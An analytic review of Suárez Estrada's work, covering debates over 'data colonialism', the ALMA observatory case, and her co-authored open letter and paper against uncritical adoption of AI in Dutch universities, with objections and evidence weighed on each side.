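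Critics have questioned whether "colonialism" is the right word. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, report that the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial. He added that crude uses of the word make formerly colonised countries look like victims who cannot act or change. Stefano Calzati objects in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence and neglect its historical and material roots. *Critiques of Data Colonialism* (Brevini, Fubara-Manuel and colleagues, 2024) presents differing views on whether researchers in the field should adopt the concept.

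Another obvious objection is that clicking "accept" involves none of the violence of colonial rule. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that Couldry concedes nobody threatens users with force but points to other parallels, including the appropriation of resources and the concentration of the value they produce in a few corporations. In ASA SKAT's *Q&A with Ulises A. Mejias, co-author of Data Grab* (2025), the interviewer sums up Couldry and Mejias's later argument as saying that the violence has become "frictionless". Suárez Estrada and Lehuedé call the internet's relation to territory rough rather than frictionless. Both descriptions can be true, since the people who accept the terms usually aren't the people who live beside the mine.

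Couldry and Mejias respond to the suggestion that capitalism alone explains all this by arguing that capitalism itself grew out of colonial plantations, slavery and seized land. This is a good reason to study capitalism and colonialism together, but it doesn't show that data extraction today is colonial. They raise a similar objection to Michael Kwet's rival theory of digital colonialism, which they think could be redescribed as global surveillance capitalism. A critic could say the same of their own theory. The taxi passenger loses privacy because a company seeks profit and no law stops it, and calling this colonial adds little to the explanation.

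The term "colonial" explains more in the Atacama. The Incas annexed the Lickan Antay's land, Spain took it from the Incas, and it later passed to Bolivia and then, in 1883, to Chile. This history explains why a state agency in Santiago could grant a concession on the Lickan Antay's mountain. It does not explain why officials preferred the observatory, since governments also override small communities with no colonial past. A comparison with such a community would help to separate the effect of colonial history from that of being a small community.

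The case also fits poorly with Couldry and Mejias's definition of data colonialism, because the data are about galaxies, not people's lives. A Lickan Antay leader told Lehuedé that ALMA was extractivist because it occupied the territory and took knowledge away without leaving any behind, but "not in a literal way because it does not extract anything".

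## Her case against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities

Between June and September 2025, Suárez Estrada co-wrote three texts about AI in universities. Readers can assume that she endorses their arguments, but not that she came up with any particular one.

### Critical AI literacy

She is first author of the earliest, *Critical AI Literacy* (2025), written with the communication researcher Barbara Müller and the computational cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij. It appeared on 12 June in the RCSC Author Collective's *Sustainability Dispatch*, a Radboud newsletter. The four ask how universities can resist being "coopted and corrupted" by the AI industries' agendas. They want to get beyond "hegemonic" views of sustainability, meaning those so dominant that most people take them for common sense.

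Critical AI literacy is the ability to question what AI products are, whom they serve and whether to use them, as opposed to skill in operating them. A student may write good prompts without knowing whose writing the company trained its model on or what happens to the essay she pastes in.

Suárez Estrada also helped to organise *Summer School Critical AI Literacy*, a course at Radboud from 23 to 27 June 2025 for policymakers and people who use AI. Participants studied how AI works, the hype about it, and the harm its supply chain does to people and the environment. They also drew the points where their values, their profession and their use of AI agreed or clashed. One session covered the difference between AI for sustainability and the sustainability of AI. For example, if a university uses a program to heat its lecture halls more efficiently, the first concerns the gas it saves and the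 second concerns the electricity the program uses.

The course organisers wrote that recent AI tools were "unlocking new possibilities" as well as raising concerns, and they promised participants the knowledge to make informed decisions. The open letter, dated the last day of the course, sets out what universities should decide. Suárez Estrada can hold a position and still teach others to weigh the question, but the organisers' text would make the question seem more open to a university manager than the letter would.

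Later in 2025 Guest, Suárez Estrada and van Rooij published *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies*. They name five literacies: conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality, respect for expertise, and slow science, which means giving research the time it needs. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objected that this set treated symptoms and that one could equally well build a set on gender equality, peace or ecological thinking (Downes, 2025). He has a point about decoloniality and slow science, since someone could reject both and still judge a chatbot well. It is harder to see how anyone could judge one well without clear concepts or some respect for expertise.

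The best guide to what she emphasizes is the Radboud Center for Sustainability Challenges' announcement of her public lecture on 10 June 2026, *Against the uncritical adoption of AI technologies in education*, although it is unsigned. Its themes include students' loss of skills, as well as land, water and energy, racism and sexism, digital sovereignty, and how AI and sustainability frameworks reproduce inequalities between the global North and South. Much of this continues her Berlin research. The announcement also refers to an "exponential increase" in fraud and plagiarism but gives no figures. A rise in recorded cases could be partly due to lecturers checking more.

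### The open letter and the position paper

The *Open Letter* (2025) of 27 June is addressed to the boards of Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences. It carries the names of 31 academics, with Suárez Estrada third after Guest and van Rooij. They make five demands:

- Resist the introduction of AI in university software.
- Ban AI in student assignments, as universities ban essay mills.
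- Stop normalising the hype about AI.
- Protect the freedom of staff to apply these principles in their teaching, their research and the computer systems they have to use.
- Sustain critical thinking about AI, free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding causes.

They also want universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies.

*Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* followed in September and argued at greater length that universities should counter the industry's marketing. Suárez Estrada is the second of its 18 authors, after Guest, and 15 of the 18 are also among the 31 names on the letter. *Digital Culture and Education* published the paper in 2026. The authors reject several common assumptions, including that universities must embrace an inevitable future and that all students either cheat or need AI.

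### Critical and uncritical use

In *Against the “Against”*, published on Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects that the paper treats all use of AI as uncritical adoption. He openly wrote his reply with ChatGPT. He trains students to question AI and to use it to compare theories, and he thinks it can help academics with statistics and undergraduates with texts written for specialists. As a non-native speaker, he also uses it to polish his English so that reviewers judge his ideas rather than his fluency.

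The letter partly supports his view. Its signatories ask for critical engagement with technology, by which they mean thinking critically about AI rather than using AI to think critically. They describe no good use of AI in teaching and call the companies' models "not only useless to us, but also harmful". Their ban would cover Schimmack's exercises if students did them as assignments.

The paper would allow some uses of AI. Guest and colleagues judge AI by five principles of research integrity: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. A researcher could use a tool if she disclosed it, if someone had validated it for that purpose, and if it was open source and gave reproducible results. The tool would also have to be legal and harm nobody, and the company's agenda could have no influence on her research. Schimmack's use of ChatGPT meets the disclosure condition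 but not the open-source one. Both sides distinguish good use from bad, but they disagree about whether disclosure and careful checking are enough.

His example about language is the hardest for Suárez Estrada's side to answer. According to Vessuri, journals already distrust Latin surnames, and a chatbot that makes a Mexican researcher's English more fluent removes another reason for reviewers to mark her down. A decolonial theorist could reply that the chatbot helps her meet the demand for fluent English but leaves that demand in place. That is true, but the researcher has to publish under the present rules.

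Downes (2025) raises a different objection, finding it odd to call the adoption of AI uncritical when he has never seen a technology draw so much criticism in his field. But the people who criticise AI are often not the people who adopt it. A lecturer who finds a chatbot in her word processor after an update hasn't evaluated it, even if her colleagues have written many critical articles about AI.

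Downes also thinks the paper should defend university values such as openness and sustainability directly, because attacking AI helps the paper's opponents more than it helps those values. This criticism is only partly fair, since the five principles directly defend research integrity. It is stronger on sustainability. A cap on a university's combined emissions from flights, buildings and computing could restrict AI only where its emissions were high.

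### Tobacco, funding and the word "AI"

The comparison with tobacco is largely about research funding. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest says the tobacco industry long cited university research it had subsidised to claim its products were healthy. Van Rooij adds that the AI industry now funds much of the academic research on AI, which could distort knowledge in a similar way. The letter's signatories put petroleum companies in the same group.

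Universities depend on AI companies for more than grants. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses how data, computing power and talent have concentrated in private laboratories and elite institutions. It concludes that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should instead become evaluators and curators of knowledge. Evaluators must be independent of what they evaluate, so this conclusion strengthens the letter's demand about financial ties.

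Dependence alone does not show that research is distorted, though. Showing that would require comparing company-funded and independent studies of the same product. The comparison with tobacco is also a poor guide to harm, because a cigarette damages the lungs however thoughtfully a person smokes it, while a chatbot's effect on a student probably depends on how she uses it.

Suárez Estrada and her co-authors object that terms such as "generative AI" are designed to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. The claim that this is deliberate would need evidence of who promoted the terms and why. Their claim that the terms are vague is easier to support. In *AI in onderwijs*, the education blogger Pedro De Bruyckere (2026) discusses a new meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It found large benefits of AI for learning, but he considers its conclusions limited because the underlying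 studies were weak and very diverse. An average across very different products is not a good measure of how well any one of them works.

The letter is vague in the same way. Its signatories want to ban "AI" in assignments but don't say whether that includes translation programs or grammar checkers. They also write that the unfettered introduction of AI contravenes the spirit of the EU's AI Act, but don't name a provision. In chem-bla-ics' *AI Technologies in Academia*, a blogger who had considered signing had trouble with these opening paragraphs and read the Act. He found its distinction between rule-based programs and machine learning rather vague too, and noted that it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. That exemption would not cover a commercial chatbot in a lecture course, so it doesn't refute the signatories.

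### Students' skills

The signatories write that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". The *Open Letter* supports this with a reading list rather than a source for each claim. The list includes a 2025 article by Michael Gerlich on AI tools and critical thinking, and Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* from 1983. Bainbridge's best-known irony is that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the difficult part but gives them too little practice for it. Guest similarly argues that students who have learned only through automation won't be able to solve problems when something breaks.

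Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, cites experiments that support the worry. In a 2025 comparison, people who wrote essays with AI help showed weaker neural connectivity and did worse over time. In other controlled experiments, AI reduced creative thinking both when it gave people the answer and when it guided them through the steps. The result for guidance matters for Schimmack's position because he recommends something similar. But a laboratory task on creativity is very different from a term of statistics, and Trotta says only that the findings seem to suggest a loss of people's own ideas.

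Other results are mixed. *AIEd Research Weekly Update #3* (AI in Education Knowledge Base, 2026) reports that AI feedback matched teachers' feedback when students revised their work, but teachers' feedback did more for motivation. It also reports that a chatbot fell short of a fellow student. *AI in de klas* (De Bruyckere, 2026) describes a randomised study in which AI could save teachers time but did not automatically improve pupils' results.

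Revisions are also an ambiguous measure of learning. A student's second draft may be better after AI feedback, but only a later essay written without help would show whether she has become a better writer. Any study that measures work done with AI has this problem, and such studies tend to overstate how much AI helps students learn.

The quantity of research does not help much. In *De problemen met al dat onderzoek naar AI en onderwijs*, De Bruyckere (2026) reports that a Stanford collection of papers on AI in schools grew from 818 in October 2025 to more than 1,100 a few months later. He writes that he hardly knows anymore which new studies are worth discussing. One prominent meta-analysis has already been retracted. Research on universities has similar faults. *Practitioner Beliefs and Behaviors in AI-Enhanced Education* (2026) notes that many studies of teaching staff are descriptive and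 cover a single institution. It also cites reviews on critical thinking that recommend guided use, in which teachers show students how to verify what AI produces.

"Has been shown" is therefore too strong. The evidence supports concern about students who let AI do the thinking, but it does not show that every use hinders learning. A simpler justification for the ban on AI in assignments is that a writing exercise only works if the student does the writing. That reason applies to an essay meant to teach argument, but not obviously to a project in which students test a chatbot's claims against the literature.

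Enforcing a ban would be difficult. The signatories say it isn't their role to police cheating, but somebody would have to investigate breaches of a rule against using AI at home. In the Netherlands, examination boards do this work, and the announcement of Suárez Estrada's lecture describes them as overworked. A university could move more writing into supervised rooms, but this would displace the long, slow assignments the signatories want to protect.

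### What AI can do

The signatories also claim that AI technologies "do not have the advertised capacities". Guest went further in Radboud's news item, saying that AI cannot produce "actual, qualitative academic work". Results from 2026 have made her statement out of date. In November 2026, The Quantum Insider reported that a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. The system found the proof on the third day of a run.

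The proof is also evidence against a deeper claim in the letter, that AI models are built to produce output without regard for truth, so that what they produce is at best accidentally true. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote the same month that human experts had gone through and understood it. When there is a reliable way to check a model's output, it matters little whether the model was built to aim for truth.

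A lecturer who asks a chatbot to summarise a novel has no such checker. The proof therefore does not show that every advertisement is accurate, and a university still has to test each product on the task it wants done, as the paper's principle of scrupulousness requires.

Most of the case doesn't depend on the claim about AI's ability. Universities ban essay mills even though they can deliver good essays. The argument about skills gets stronger as AI improves, because a better chatbot makes it easier to pass without learning anything. Trotta's version doesn't depend on AI failing either. He thinks AI is very promising, but that academia exists to advance knowledge for humans, and that students who never learn to reason like scientists will be unable to supervise the machines.

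However, the models' ability does affect whether their harms are justified. A useless product justifies no environmental harm. If the product is useful, a university has to compare the benefits with the harm, and the signatories avoided that comparison by calling the models useless.

### Environmental and labour costs

Suárez Estrada's expertise is closest to the arguments about the environment, where universities have little evidence. *Environmental contradictions of large language models in higher education* (2025) describes universities as racing to adopt AI while its environmental impact remains largely obscured. This is a good reason for universities to demand figures from suppliers before signing a contract, but it is not evidence that the impact is large.

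The lecture announcement refers to scaling effects. For example, if 25,000 students each send 20 requests a day, the university generates half a million requests daily, and resource use that looks trivial for one request may not be trivial in total. To judge the total, the university would need to know how much electricity and water each request uses, and where the data centre gets them. It could then compare this with what it uses for heating or travel. The location matters most for Suárez Estrada's argument, because using the same amount of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one.

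The complaints about labour concern writers and data workers. Radboud's news item lists plagiarism and the theft of other people's writing, which companies used to train AI. Whether this was illegal is partly for the courts to decide, and calling it "theft" assumes that it was. The letter's reading list includes Billy Perrigo's 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than two dollars an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. The report covers one company at one time, so it can't show what data workers earn in 2026. A university could respond by asking AI suppliers about pay, as it might when buying clothing or coffee, without giving up AI altogether.

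### Responses in Dutch universities

Radboud University's stated policy differs greatly from the letter on most practical points, although it is not a reply to it. In *Sustainability and AI are and will remain important topics*, the university commits to using AI responsibly and asks where it should deliberately choose not to use it. It wants all students to understand what AI can and cannot do and to judge when using it conflicts with academic values. But it is also exploring AI for its own administration and developing AI for schools with educational technology companies.

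The university also gives its critics a platform. It publicised the position paper and hosts a project on critical AI literacy. Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)* cites Suárez Estrada's June 2025 text and describes the project, which aims to help people resist or reclaim AI in their own work. This partly meets the letter's demand for critical thinking about AI. It does not meet the demand to keep AI out of university software, since lecturers who are free to object to a program may still have to use it.

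Academics at Leiden have taken different sides. Andrea Reyes Elizondo, a co-author of the paper, presented its arguments there on 6 February 2026. She complains in the seminar notice, Leiden University's *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2026), that academics, students and support staff had no say when software updates came bundled with chatbots. Ludo Juurlink was more hopeful in his inaugural lecture as professor in October 2026. He called AI both hype and hope, and said it could revolutionise education if people take action, according to Leiden University's *Technology should serve education, not the other way around* (2026).

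The letter's first demand is to "resist" AI in university software. *Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education* (2025) summarises this as critical evaluation, a milder demand that Radboud could accept without changing much.
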